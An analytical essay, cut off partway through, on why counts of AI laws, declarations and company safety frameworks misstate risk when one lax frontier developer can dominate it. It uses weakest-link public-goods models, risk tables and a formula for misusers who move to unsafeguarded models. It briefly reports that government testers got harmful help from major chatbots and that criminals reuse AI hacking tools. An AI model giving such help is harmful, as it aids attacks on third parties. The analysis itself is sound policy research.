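# Why counts of AI policy adoption mislead when risk depends on the least-constrained developer

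## What counts of AI laws, pledges and safety policies record

AI governance is the body of laws, international agreements and company rules that guide how people build and use artificial intelligence. Researchers, governments and journalists often report its progress as a number, such as the number of laws passed, countries that have signed a declaration, or companies that have published a safety policy. An adoption count is the number of states or firms that have adopted a given kind of policy. Totals of laws are counts of texts rather than adopters, but they also give every entry the same weight. A growing count does not necessarily mean that risk is falling, though it can look that way. Whether risk falls depends on how the danger arises, and for some of the worst dangers of AI, one developer without adequate precautions may be enough to cause harm, even if many others have taken precautions.

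A ranking in the *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly statistical survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, shows the difficulty with counting laws. Among the G20 countries, the United States passed the most AI-related laws between 2016 and 2025, with 25, followed by South Korea with 17 and France and Japan with ten each. China, which has released more AI models than any country except the United States, passed one.

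The ranking does not measure how tightly countries regulate AI, because it counts only enacted legislation. It suggests that American developers face the most rules and Chinese developers almost none, but Chinese agencies also issue binding rules of their own. In March 2025, for instance, Chinese regulators finalised mandatory labels for AI-generated content. Stanford HAI lists those rules among the year's main policy events, yet they add nothing to a count of laws. The country chart also has no bar for the European Union, whose AI Act covers more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any American state law, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS.

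The American figure has the opposite flaw. None of the 25 is a general federal law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One of them, the Take It Down Act of 2025, makes it a crime to distribute intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours. The law is substantial, but it does not affect how a company tests or guards its most capable model. A federal bill on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act, existed in late 2026, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, reported on 1 December that one of its two authors was still reworking it and might go ahead without the other. According to CSIS, the federal government had already issued an export-control directive on 12 June 2026 that blocked access to Mythos and Fable, two models by the company Anthropic,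 for anyone who was not a US citizen. A count of laws does not include that directive.

A frontier developer is an organisation whose best model is at most a few months behind the frontier. Lawmakers need a more precise definition, so they usually set a threshold for the computation used to train a model, sometimes together with one for its cost or the developer's revenue. The European threshold is lower than the American ones, and the EU can also designate models below it as posing a systemic risk.

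Catastrophic risk has no single legal definition. The current American state bills on frontier models set the threshold at more than 50 or 100 deaths, depending on the bill, or more than $1 billion in damage. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes that an AI system commits with little human control, and most also cover loss of control over AI. The EU also includes disrupted infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm. People who fear a catastrophe from one careless developer mostly mean the narrower American kind.

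The least-constrained developer is the frontier developer with the weakest precautions actually in force at a given time, though it may still be subject to laws. A constraint is anything that makes a developer take precautions it would otherwise skip, whether a law, a public commitment or an internal practice. A model's weights are the numerical parameters that determine how it turns an input into an output, and whoever holds them can run the model. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights and gives up control of the model entirely, because anyone can then run or alter it.

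### How the counts are made

The G20 figures come from Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital legislation. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) describes the method. Automated searches of legislative websites look for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", and AI-based text analysis and manual checks then sort the results. Pending bills are excluded, and each law counts once, so an omnibus law with a dozen AI clauses adds as much to the count as a law with one. A law meant to promote AI also counts as one law. Stanford HAI's examples of recent AI legislation include a Japanese act that sets out a national framework for AI research, development and use.

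The G20 countries passed 11 such laws in 2025. Our World in Data expects its next update in April 2027, so no comparable figure for 2026 exists yet. Readers also can't directly compare the 2026 edition of the AI Index with the previous one, because Stanford HAI changed its method between them. Both publishers warn, in Stanford HAI's words, that "Volume is also not a measure of significance", since one major law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones.

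The number of AI laws attributed to American states depends on who counts them. For 2025, Stanford HAI reports 150, up from fewer than ten in 2020. Its researchers searched the websites of all fifty legislatures and kept only bills whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence", and they warn that this filter probably misses some relevant laws. MultiState.ai's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 144 laws for the same year, out of 1,208 bills introduced. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, gives 159, based on the tracker run by the centre he directs at New York University. The highest and lowest totals differ by 15, which is more than the number of national AI laws the whole G20 passed that year.

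Brennen counted 109 state AI laws in 2026 by 1 July, compared with 121 by the same date a year earlier. In the autumn, California's governor signed 13 laws that limit AI and more than a dozen on children's online safety, some of which cover chatbots (Blank Rome, *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download*, 2026). In late October, New York restricted how companion chatbots may behave with minors (Associated Press, *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids*, 2026). The full-year total will therefore be well above 109.

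Few of these laws concern frontier models. Fourteen of those enacted by July 2026 deal with companion chatbots and at least six with health insurers' use of AI. In 2025 California and New York required developers of frontier models to adopt safety frameworks, assess critical risks and report serious incidents. Those are two of the 159 laws in Brennen's count. Illinois has since joined them, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists these three as the states with frontier legislation in October 2026. Connecticut adopted one part of this approach, whistleblower protection, but not the risk assessments or incident reports.

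National strategies are easier to adopt than laws, and a count of them records even less than a count of laws. Stanford HAI uses data from Oxford Insights, a consultancy, that show whether a government has published a strategy but not whether, or how well, it has carried the strategy out. Stanford HAI tells readers to take the data as "policy intent rather than actual progress". Counts of signatures on summit declarations have a similar limitation. Sixty countries signed the declaration from the Paris summit of February 2025, which the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign.

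Counts of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, can miss institutes that change their names. Britain has renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the American one has become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A list compiled by title would have dropped both, although they kept working. The American centre already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to examine models, and CSIS reports that in 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for evaluations before release.

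Counts of company policies usually cover safety frameworks, which are published policies on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. A typical framework names a threshold, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and commits the company to test for it and to tighten security or hold back the model if tests suggest the model is close to the threshold. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted twelve companies with such a policy in December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

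Even the count of twelve depends on what qualifies. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* separates two companies from the rest: Samsung, which has a framework for AI that runs on its own devices, and IBM, which has summarised its governance practices but has no framework for severe risks. Including Samsung's framework would raise the count to thirteen.

By July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks, but the count did not change because it already included all five. Revisions do not affect it. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 to 3.4, but the company has counted as one throughout. METR adds that its index of these policies "should not be considered an endorsement of their substance". The frameworks are also no longer entirely voluntary, since California's SB 53 now requires large frontier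 developers to write, publish and comply with one.

### What the counts are good for

A count can be sound evidence when the same people apply the same method at regular intervals. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal funds. By Brennen's count, 29 states had enacted a new AI law by 1 July 2026, compared with 39 by the same date in 2025. The number of laws fell much less steeply, so federal pressure may have reduced the number of states that legislate more than the amount of legislation. Brennen cautions that ten of the 21 states without a new law were still in session, and he found no simple pattern by party or by the federal money at stake.

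Counts also show which issues legislators are turning to. Two states passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025, and fourteen did so in the first half of 2026. The harms these laws address fall on individual users, and each law protects its state's residents even if neighbouring states don't pass one. The number of states with a law is therefore a fairly good measure of how widely people are protected.

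Repeated adoption of similar rules can matter for frontier AI too. CSIS compared nine sets of frontier rules from American states, the EU and industry, and found four measures in all nine: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. CSIS argues that the states' experiments could serve as a blueprint for a federal law. If so, another similar state law may have some value even if it binds no additional developer, because it makes a federal law easier to pass.

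### Content, compliance and coverage

A count of policies can mislead because the policies require little (a failure of content), nobody carries them out (compliance), or they bind the wrong parties (coverage). Fixing one of these failures does not necessarily help with another.

Company safety frameworks vary widely in content, even within a short list. All twelve in METR's comparison describe safeguards for deployment, but only nine set capability thresholds, and only eight state conditions under which the company would halt development. Those from Naver, Cohere, Amazon and xAI state no such conditions. Cohere's framework deals mainly with matters such as malware, insecure code and discriminatory outputs, yet it counts the same as a policy on biological weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an assessment of AI companies by a non-profit that campaigns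 on risks from advanced technology, concluded that the newer frameworks still "have weak teeth", with some lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who decides.

Government totals can count a policy that removes rules the same way as one that imposes them. Stanford HAI counted 58 AI-related federal regulations in the United States in 2025. Those it highlights include the executive order "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which told agencies to suspend or rescind actions taken under the previous administration's safety order, and an export-control rule on advanced chips and model weights that the government withdrew in May 2025.

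In 2026, one author graded the content of 21 governance instruments, including the EU AI Act, a summit declaration and several company frameworks, on how they address 29 kinds of risk. An instrument scored 0 if it never mentioned a risk, 1 if it mentioned the risk but did nothing about it, 2 if it set specific requirements or recommended practices, and 3 if its provisions were backed by enforcement such as audits or penalties. The average across all 609 pairs of instrument and risk was 0.64. When the risks were grouped into eight broad domains, 58% of the pairs of instrument and domain scored 0 and only 2% scored 3.

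These scores are one person's judgements, and the average is low partly because of how the scoring was designed. A company's policy on weapons and cyberattacks scores zero on unemployment and market concentration, which it was never meant to address. The average also gives every instrument equal weight, as a count does. Comparing individual scores is more useful. On alignment and control, roughly whether AI systems do what people intend and remain under their authority, Anthropic's voluntary policy scored 2.3 and the binding EU AI Act scored 1.3. By this author's scoring, the most detailed provisions on a risk central to the catastrophe debate were in a policy that Anthropic could rewrite.

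Compliance depends on what happens after a law is adopted. New York's law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, counts toward the 2025 total of AI laws but takes effect only on 1 January 2027. On 17 November 2026, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce it, and was still looking for lawyers to staff the unit later that month, according to Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). Colorado's broad law on algorithmic discrimination, signed in May 2024, was among the first of its kind, but legislators postponed its main compliance dates to mid-2026 and then narrowed its scope. A running total of enactments still counts the original law in full, because later delays and cuts do not reduce the total.

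Compliance with company frameworks is even harder to establish from outside. A missed statutory deadline is public, but a skipped test inside a company may not be, and the Future of Life Institute's complaint about independent audits applies here. A published framework shows that a company has a policy, but outsiders would need access to the company's tests and decisions to know whether staff followed it when a launch date was near.

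The argument about the least-constrained developer concerns which developers a policy covers. Better drafting and stricter enforcement change what adopters do, but they don't affect developers outside the policy. Even if all twelve companies with frameworks had excellent ones and followed them faithfully, Mistral AI of France and the Chinese developers Zhipu AI, Minimax and 01.AI would still be on METR's list of companies that had promised a framework under the 2024 Seoul commitments but had not published one by late 2025. A framework from any of these four would raise the count to thirteen, but so would one from a company whose models are years behind.

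The same mismatch appears between countries. Stanford HAI found national strategies spreading fastest among countries that had no formal AI policy five years earlier, and more than half of the new strategies in 2024 came from emerging economies. Model development is distributed differently. Epoch AI's data cover roughly 3,700 models released worldwide by the end of 2025, of which 1,618 were American, 849 were Chinese and two came from Latin America and the Caribbean. This tally is only a rough guide to the frontier because it includes many small models and undercounts regions with poor documentation, but Stanford HAI also describes advanced model development as concentrated in a few countries. If ten countries without a frontier developer passed AI laws, the count would rise by ten, but precautions at every frontier developer would stay the same unless those laws reached foreign companies.

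A count can also understate coverage. California's SB 53 is only one of the 159 state laws of 2025, but it applies to large frontier developers, whose precautions matter most for catastrophic risk. Because the number of adopters can overstate or understate coverage, assessing a policy also requires knowing which developers it leaves out and how much harm one of them could do while all the others take care.

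## How separate precautions combine into one level of risk

When one developer is careless, how much the careful ones achieve depends on how their separate precautions combine. Economists study this problem in public goods, such as flood protection, which benefit everyone in a group, including people who contributed nothing. The standard model adds up each person's contribution. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described two other rules and argued that people behave differently under each.

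His example was Anarchia, a low-lying island at risk of flooding. *Flooding and the weak link game* (2012), a post on a behavioural economics blog, retells the story with four owners, who each decide how high a dike to build on their own land. The island stays dry if all four dikes are high, but a single low dike lets in water that floods all four properties, and the owners of the high dikes have wasted their effort.

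Write gᵢ for what party i contributes and G for the level of protection that everyone ends up with. The three rules are then:

- Sum: G = g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ. Every contribution raises the level, as when all the islanders pile sandbags on one shared wall.
- Weakest link: G = min(g₁, g₂, …, gₙ). The lowest contribution sets the level, as on Anarchia.
- Best shot: G = max(g₁, g₂, …, gₙ). The highest contribution sets the level, as when a town has several walls, one behind another, and needs only one of them to hold.

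A count of contributors means something different under each rule. Suppose ten owners each build either a standard dike or none. Under the sum rule, nine builders provide nine tenths of the possible protection, so the count measures protection exactly. Under the weakest-link rule, nine builders provide no protection until the tenth joins them. Under the best-shot rule, one builder protects everybody and the other nine add nothing.

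Weakest links are common outside flood control. Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* collects examples from earlier economists, including a convoy that sails at the speed of its slowest ship and an orchestra whose performance one bad player can spoil. *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks* adds computer networks, power grids and oil pipelines, where the failure of one component may disable the whole system. The parts don't have to be physically connected. A single spectacular terrorist attack can make a government's entire counter-terrorism policy look like a failure, however many other targets the government protected.

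### Between the sum and the weakest link

Many cases fall between these rules, because a low contribution does more damage than under a sum but doesn't cancel everything else. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a short correction to his original paper, describes one way to model them. The method ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and adds them up, giving larger contributions smaller weights. The result is the ordinary sum if every weight is 1, and the weakest-link rule if the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the rest have a weight of 0.

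Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, used a formula that covers a wider range:

G = (β₁g₁^ρ + β₂g₂^ρ + … + βₙgₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Each β is a positive number that sets how much a party's contribution matters, since some owners may have a longer coast than others. The exponent ρ determines how well a high contribution can make up for a low one. With ρ = 1 and every β equal to 1, the formula is the plain sum. When ρ is below 1 and the β's are equal, an extra unit from a low contributor raises protection more than an extra unit from a high contributor. Economists call such a good "weaker-link". *Weak Links, Good Shots and other Public Good Games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2006), an earlier version of the paper, showed that with equal β's the formula approaches the minimum as ρ falls towards minus infinity. As ρ rises towards plus infinity, it approaches the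 maximum.

Suppose one dike is one metre high and another is four metres, and let each β be ½, so that the formula gives a kind of average. As ρ decreases, the level of protection falls toward the height of the lower dike. It is 2.5 metres, the ordinary mean, when ρ = 1, 1.6 metres when ρ = −1, and about 1.15 metres when ρ = −5. In the limit it is one metre. Now suppose that ρ = −1 and one of the dikes can be raised by a metre. Raising the low dike increases protection from 1.6 to 2.67 metres, while raising the high dike increases it only to 1.67, a sixteenth of the gain. A count that gives both improvements equal credit is therefore badly wrong, although raising the high dike still helps a little, which it wouldn't under a strict weakest-link rule.

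### From dikes to probabilities

A catastrophe either happens or doesn't, so a probability is a better measure of safety than a height. Let pᵢ be the probability that developer i causes a catastrophe within some period, such as ten years. Suppose also that these events are independent, so that a failure at one developer makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely. The world avoids a catastrophe only if every developer avoids one. The chance of that is the product of the developers' separate chances of avoiding one, and the total risk R is whatever remains:

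R = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Now let developer j adopt a policy that lowers its own probability by Δpⱼ. Only one factor in the product changes, and the total risk falls by

Δpⱼ × the product of (1 − pᵢ) over all the other developers

The product is the probability that no other developer causes a catastrophe. It appears because developer j's precautions make no difference if another developer causes one anyway. A count adds one for each adopter, as if every Δpⱼ were the same size.

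Two cases with ten developers each show when that is a good approximation. The numbers are hypothetical. In the first case, every developer starts at a probability of 2%. In the second, one developer starts at 15% and the other nine at 0.4% each. Adoption cuts a developer's probability tenfold in both cases. The table gives the total risk. For the second case, "nine developers" means the nine safer ones, and "one developer" means the riskiest.

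| Who adopts | Ten developers at 2% each | One at 15%, nine at 0.4% each |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 18.3% | 18.0% |
| Nine developers | 3.75% | 15.3% |
| One developer | 16.8% | 5.0% |
| All ten | 2.0% | 1.9% |

The two groups have almost the same total risk as each other before any developer adopts, and again once all ten have. Among equal developers, nine adopters achieve 89% of the full reduction, so a count of nine out of ten closely matches the reduction in risk. Among unequal developers, the nine safer ones achieve only 17% of the full reduction, while the riskiest developer achieves 81% if it is the only adopter. Its adoption lowers the total risk by 13 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for the first of the safer developers to adopt.

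Each developer in the table contributes separately to the total risk, so every developer's precautions lower it. This makes the risk closer to an additive risk than to a weakest-link risk, in which the party with the fewest precautions sets the level whatever the others do. When the probabilities are small, R is roughly their sum. The nine safer developers contribute 3.6 of the 18.6 percentage points in that sum, so they can't lower it by more than 3.6 points. Unequal risk is therefore enough to make a count of adopters misleading, even without a strict weakest link.

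Smaller differences between developers also matter. If nine developers start at 1% each and the tenth at 9%, the total risk is 16.9%. Adoption by the nine lowers it to 9.8%, and adoption by the tenth alone lowers it to 9.5%. The total risk is therefore nearly the same whether the adoption count is nine or one.

These errors would tend to cancel out over many policies if the riskiest developer adopted as often as any other, but careful developers are likely to adopt voluntary policies first. A developer that already takes precautions gives up little by promising to continue, while a careless one would have to change how it works. Adopting may not even lower a careful developer's own risk, since a policy that only writes down existing practice has a Δpⱼ of zero.

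The adoption count can rise along with the risk. Suppose all ten of the equal developers have adopted the policy, which brings the total risk to 2.0%. If an eleventh company reaches the frontier and adopts the same policy, with the same 0.2% probability, the count rises to eleven and the total risk rises to 2.2%, because something can now go wrong at one more company.

The result also depends on the assumption that developers fail independently. They may share a weakness, for instance if they all rely on a safety technique that turns out not to work. In the extreme case their failures overlap completely, so whenever a safer developer fails, every riskier one fails too. The total risk then equals the largest single probability, which is the weakest-link rule. With ten developers at 2% each, the total is 2%. It stays there after nine have adopted and falls to 0.2% only when the tenth does.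 If one developer is at 15%, the total stays at 15% whether or not the other nine adopt. Complete overlap makes the starting risk lower than independence does, because the failures coincide instead of adding up, but it also makes a count of partial adoption almost no guide to the total risk.

Nobody knows the real probabilities, and they may change as other developers adopt a policy, since rivals can respond by becoming more or less careful. The number of adopters is a fairly good measure of risk if the frontier developers are about equally dangerous and their failures would be mostly unrelated, but if one developer is much more dangerous than the rest, we need to know whether it is among the adopters.

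### Why the weakest link might take care

Hirshleifer also asked what precautions people would choose, and his answer was hopeful. When total protection is the sum of everyone's precautions, people are tempted to free-ride by enjoying protection that others provide. On Anarchia, free-riding doesn't work. If the other three owners are going to build high dikes, the fourth must build one too or be flooded. Hirshleifer thought this helped to explain why people often behave unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their part.

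In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) later tested the theory in the laboratory by having people choose contributions under all three rules. The theory predicted the least free-riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule, where one person's effort is enough for everyone. When participants moved in sequence, the results strongly confirmed the predictions for all three rules. In a harder version, participants made sealed bids at the same time and came only part of the way towards the ideal result.

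When people contribute in turn, someone who contributes a lot can expect the next person to see it and match it, because anything less would waste the first contribution and leave both worse off. When they submit sealed bids, each person has to guess what the others will contribute. AI developers are closer to the sealed-bid case, because outsiders can rarely check whether a company follows its safety framework.

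Guessing is difficult because the weakest-link game has bad stable outcomes as well as good ones. Economists call an outcome a Nash equilibrium if nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. Brooks reproduces a simple version of the game from a 1998 textbook, in which two players can each give up 1 to contribute, and each receives 2 only if both do. If both contribute, each gains 1, but if only one does, that player loses 1 and the other gets nothing. Both contributing is an equilibrium, but so is neither contributing, since a lone contributor would lose 1.

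A player in this game should contribute only if the other is more than 50% likely to do so. The requirement is much stricter in larger groups. Suppose the game has ten players, the benefit arrives only if all ten contribute, and each player thinks the others decide independently. A player should then contribute only if each of the other nine is at least 93% likely to do so. If each is 90% likely, the chance that all nine contribute is 39%, and the player should keep the money. The players may all want the good outcome and still not reach it, because each player's small doubts about the others add up to serious doubt that everyone will contribute.

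Cornes and Hartley proved that when players can choose any level of contribution, every equal level from zero up to the amount the least willing player wants is an equilibrium. Everyone prefers the highest of these, and Hirshleifer expected people to settle on it. Cornes and Hartley wrote in 2007 that experiments had not supported that expectation, and *Flooding and the weak link game* reports that in many experiments people usually end up with a worse outcome. The encouraging results from 1989 therefore don't settle whether people reach the best equilibrium.

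Cornes and Hartley also found a theoretical reason for pessimism. In their model, identical players divide their income between private spending and protection, and the weaker-link formula gradually approaches the strict minimum. Unlike the weakest-link game, each weaker-link game has exactly one equilibrium, so the limit of these equilibria is a natural guess at where players will end up. If players care equally about protection and private spending, the best weakest-link outcome has each contribute half their income. At the limit, however, two players contribute only a third each, and ten players only an eleventh each. With ten players, one who contributes slightly more than the others pays the full cost but raises the common level by only about a tenth of the extra amount. Each player therefore stops early, even though all would gain if they contributed more together.

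Trust between the parties would solve the problem of beliefs, but they might still want different levels of protection. In his 1985 correction, Hirshleifer considered two people, one of whom wants less protection than the other. The less willing person sets the level, because the other gains nothing by going higher. The efficient level, which takes account of both people's costs and benefits, is between what the two want. To reach it, the less willing person would have to provide more than they would choose to, perhaps in return for payment. If that person doesn't think protection is worth any effort, as in one of Brooks's cases, the other has no reason to build a dike along the coast either.

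A developer may want fewer precautions than its rivals without being reckless. It may think a catastrophe very unlikely, or expect to bear little of the damage. If the danger is a strict weakest-link risk, that developer's preferences limit how far all the others can reduce it, even if they trust each other completely.

Differences in what people stand to gain don't always lead to low effort, though. Sheremeta (2011), in *Perfect-Substitutes, Best-Shot, and Weakest-Link Contests between Groups*, ran contests between groups of three, in which one strong player valued the prize more than the two weak players did. When a group's result depended on its best performer, the strong players made most of the effort and the weak ones free-rode. When it depended on the worst performer, there was almost no free-riding. This supports Hirshleifer's view, but the groups were small, and competing against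 another group for a prize made effort more attractive to every member. AI developers, however, are competing against the same parties whose precautions must combine with their own.

That rivalry can change the players' incentives. On Anarchia, an owner gains nothing when a neighbour spends time and money on a dike, but a developer may pull ahead while its rival spends months on tests. Suppose that in the two-player game, a player who skips precautions while the other takes them gains a lead worth 1.5. A player who skips now gets 1.5 instead of 1 if the other is careful, and 0 instead of −1 if the other is careless. Each player does better to skip whatever the other does, so both get 0, although both would prefer to take precautions and get 1. Better information about the other player's intentions doesn't help, because even a player certain that the other will be careful has a reason to skip.

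The hopeful prediction also depends on a strict weakest link. If the probabilities are independent, a careless developer doesn't cancel everyone else's precautions. When nine of ten equal developers have adopted and the tenth refuses, the total risk is 3.75% instead of 2.0%. The refusal nearly doubles the risk to the world, but most of the benefit from the others' care remains, and the developer that refuses can free-ride on it, as it could if precautions were summed. The least-constrained developer therefore has less reason to take care than an owner on Anarchia, whose own house would flood if their dike were too low.

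Brooks objects that even Anarchia isn't a true weakest link, because an owner can build a wall around their own land. In his example, two people each own half of a square island. An owner who wants to protect only their own coast needs a dike as long as two sides of the square. Adding a third side, down the middle of the island, keeps them safe even if the neighbour builds nothing. This is wasteful if both want protection, since a shared dike around the coast takes four sides, while separate efforts take five even if the neighbour makes use of the inner wall. But with an inner wall, the lowest dike no longer determines what happens to everyone. For AI, the equivalent would be a defence that protects one country or company from a catastrophe that begins with someone else's model. The weakest-link rule holds only for dangers against which nobody can build such a defence at a price they are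 willing to pay.

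## Which AI catastrophes a single careless developer can cause

The argument that one careless developer can undo the work of all the others has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A failure at one developer can be enough to cause a catastrophe.
2. Precautions at the other developers do not make up for that failure.
3. The least-constrained developer has a model capable enough to cause the catastrophe.
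4. Adoption by the other developers therefore barely lowers the risk.

Whether premise 3 holds depends on which company is least constrained at a given moment and how good its models are. Premises 1 and 2 are much more plausible for some kinds of danger than for others.

Premise 2 is ambiguous. It could mean only that careful developers' precautions don't change the careless developer's own chance of failure, which is nearly always true. In that case, the total risk can't fall below the careless developer's own risk, but the others can still reduce it towards that level. The conclusion requires the stronger claim that the total stays about the same whatever the others do. That can happen if the careless developer accounted for most of the risk from the start, like a developer at 15% alongside nine at 0.4%. It can also happen if the failures that careful developers prevent occur at the careless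 one instead.

Premise 1 depends partly on how much harm counts as a catastrophe. American state bills on frontier models set the threshold at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses a much higher threshold, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The 272 experts it surveyed over three rounds in late 2025 could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. On average, they gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous capabilities of AI systems would cause harm on that scale within five years if companies and governments added no new precautions. They put 18 of the survey's 24 risks at 10% or more.

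Some of these harms require more than one company. "Competitive dynamics", which the experts put at 16.6%, require at least two competitors, and unemployment and environmental harm build up from the activity of a whole industry. Premise 1 is more plausible for attacks that use AI as a weapon, and for harm from AI systems' own capabilities, which could occur without a human attacker. The survey can't confirm the premise even for these risks, because the experts rated whole categories of risk without distinguishing how many developers would have to fail. Saeri and colleagues also warn that their figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

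A failure at one developer is also only the start of a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides the path to disaster into four steps: something goes wrong, it affects the real world, the effects spread, and attempts to stop them fail. A developer has most control over the beginning of that sequence. Network owners, hospitals and governments control much of the rest, so one developer's failure can cause a catastrophe only if their defences are too weak to contain it. The paper treats misuse, misaligned AI systems, organisational failure and competition as separate pathways that may need different safeguards, and it rejects a single risk equation for all of them. The premises therefore need a separate test for each kind of risk.

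### Deliberate misuse

Misuse is the risk that most clearly depends on the least-constrained developer, because someone who wants help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon needs only one model that will provide it. If one model refuses, they can look for another. Switching from a safeguarded model to a less safeguarded one is called displacement. If every would-be misuser does this, careful developers' refusals don't prevent any misuse.

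Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI in London (GovAI), examined when that would happen. They asked whether a company could lower its safeguards to the level of a laxer rival with an equally capable model and leave the total risk of misuse unchanged. If it could, its safeguards were preventing no misuse in the first place. The brief names three conditions that would have to hold, and doubts each of them:

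- Misusers know about the laxer model. Williams and colleagues call this questionable. Information about a model's dangerous abilities may not be public, and a would-be attacker may turn to a famous model instead of the one that would help most.
- Misusers can switch with little friction. This is also questionable, though the brief considers switching costs low in most cases. Some models need a lot of computing power or technical work to set up, and a move from a company's chatbot to an open-weight model may be especially hard.
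- Misusers gain nothing from combining two lax models. The brief calls this unlikely, because models have different strengths and can do more harm together than either could alone.

The last condition matters because a misuser may need more than one model. If the lax model can help with every part of a plan, other developers' refusals don't hinder the misuser. But if the plan also needs help that only a well-guarded model can give, that model's developer may stop the whole plan by refusing. Premise 2 then fails, even though the misuser knows about the lax model and can use it freely.

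These verdicts are judgements, and the brief attaches no numbers to them. A simple formula shows how much depends on displacement. Suppose that safeguards cover a share c of all use, that would-be misusers are spread across models in the same way as other users, and that safeguards stop every attempt at misuse. Let s be the fraction of blocked misusers who switch to a model without safeguards and succeed there. As a share of the misuse that would occur with no safeguards anywhere, the remaining misuse is

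(1 − c) + c·s

The term 1 − c is misuse on models without safeguards, and c·s is misuse that moves to those models after safeguards block it elsewhere. With c = 0.9, the remaining misuse is 0.10 if no blocked misusers switch, 0.73 if 70% switch, and 1.00 if all of them do. The table also shows two other levels of coverage. At full coverage there is no lax model to switch to, so s is zero and no misuse remains.

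| Share of use with safeguards | Nobody would switch | 70% would switch | Everyone would switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If 70% of blocked misusers would switch to a developer without safeguards, safeguards on the first 90% of use remove 27% of misuse, and safeguards on the last 10% remove the other 73%. If none switched, safeguards on the last 10% would remove only 10%. The more easily misusers can switch, the closer misuse comes to a weakest-link risk.

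An adoption count can't stand in for the share c, because c measures use. Nine small companies that together have a tenth of all users add nine to the count and 0.1 to c, while one very popular company adds one to the count and may add 0.5 to c. Popularity matters even more if, as Williams and colleagues suggest, some misusers know only the famous models.

The formula also assumes that safeguards always work. The US Government Accountability Office found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all eventually gave testers potentially harmful help, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings*, although OpenAI says the office tested an older version of ChatGPT. If safeguards stop only a fraction b of attempts, the remaining misuse is 1 − c·b·(1 − s). With 90% coverage, 70% switching and safeguards that stop half of all attempts, remaining misuse rises from 0.73 to 0.865.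 Imperfect safeguards weaken the case for counting adopters, but they also mean the careless developer undoes less protection, since many misusers never have to switch.

Using a single value of s ignores differences between people. Suppose that 95 of 100 would-be misusers are casual, and half of them would switch if blocked, while the other five are determined and would all switch. With 90% coverage, about 57 of the 100 still succeed, including all five determined misusers. If only those five have the skill and patience to cause a catastrophe, the safeguards reduce misuse by 43% and prevent much ordinary harm, but they don't lower the catastrophic risk.

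Determined misusers probably switch models readily. A group willing to spend months on an attack can spend a few days comparing models. The Indian Express' *Bypassing firewalls, AI agents accessed data of Indian firms* describes an October 2026 advisory from CERT-In, India's computer emergency agency, about criminals who attacked Indian organisations for money with publicly available AI hacking tools. The agency found that people keep misusing and rebranding such tools, and that many copies are running in several countries. This suggests that professional attackers have little trouble finding lax tools, but it doesn't show how many of them switched after a safeguarded model refused their requests.

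GovAI's doubts about awareness and switching costs therefore probably matter less for catastrophic misuse than for misuse in general. The doubt about combining models remains, and determined misusers are the people most likely to combine them. Premise 2 is strongest when one lax model can support a whole attack, which depends on how capable the model is.

### Accidents among ordinary users

The GovAI brief defines an accident as harm from a model that behaves in a way nobody intended. Its examples include bad health advice, help with a suicide attempt, and "AI psychosis", in which a chatbot harms a user's mental health. The victims are ordinary users who were not looking for a dangerous model. A person who gets sound medical advice from a careful company's chatbot has no reason to seek worse advice elsewhere, so one company's caution shifts little of this harm to other developers.

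The harm grows with the number of people exposed. If developer i has uᵢ users and each user has a probability hᵢ of serious harm in a year, the expected number of people harmed is

u₁h₁ + u₂h₂ + … + uₙhₙ

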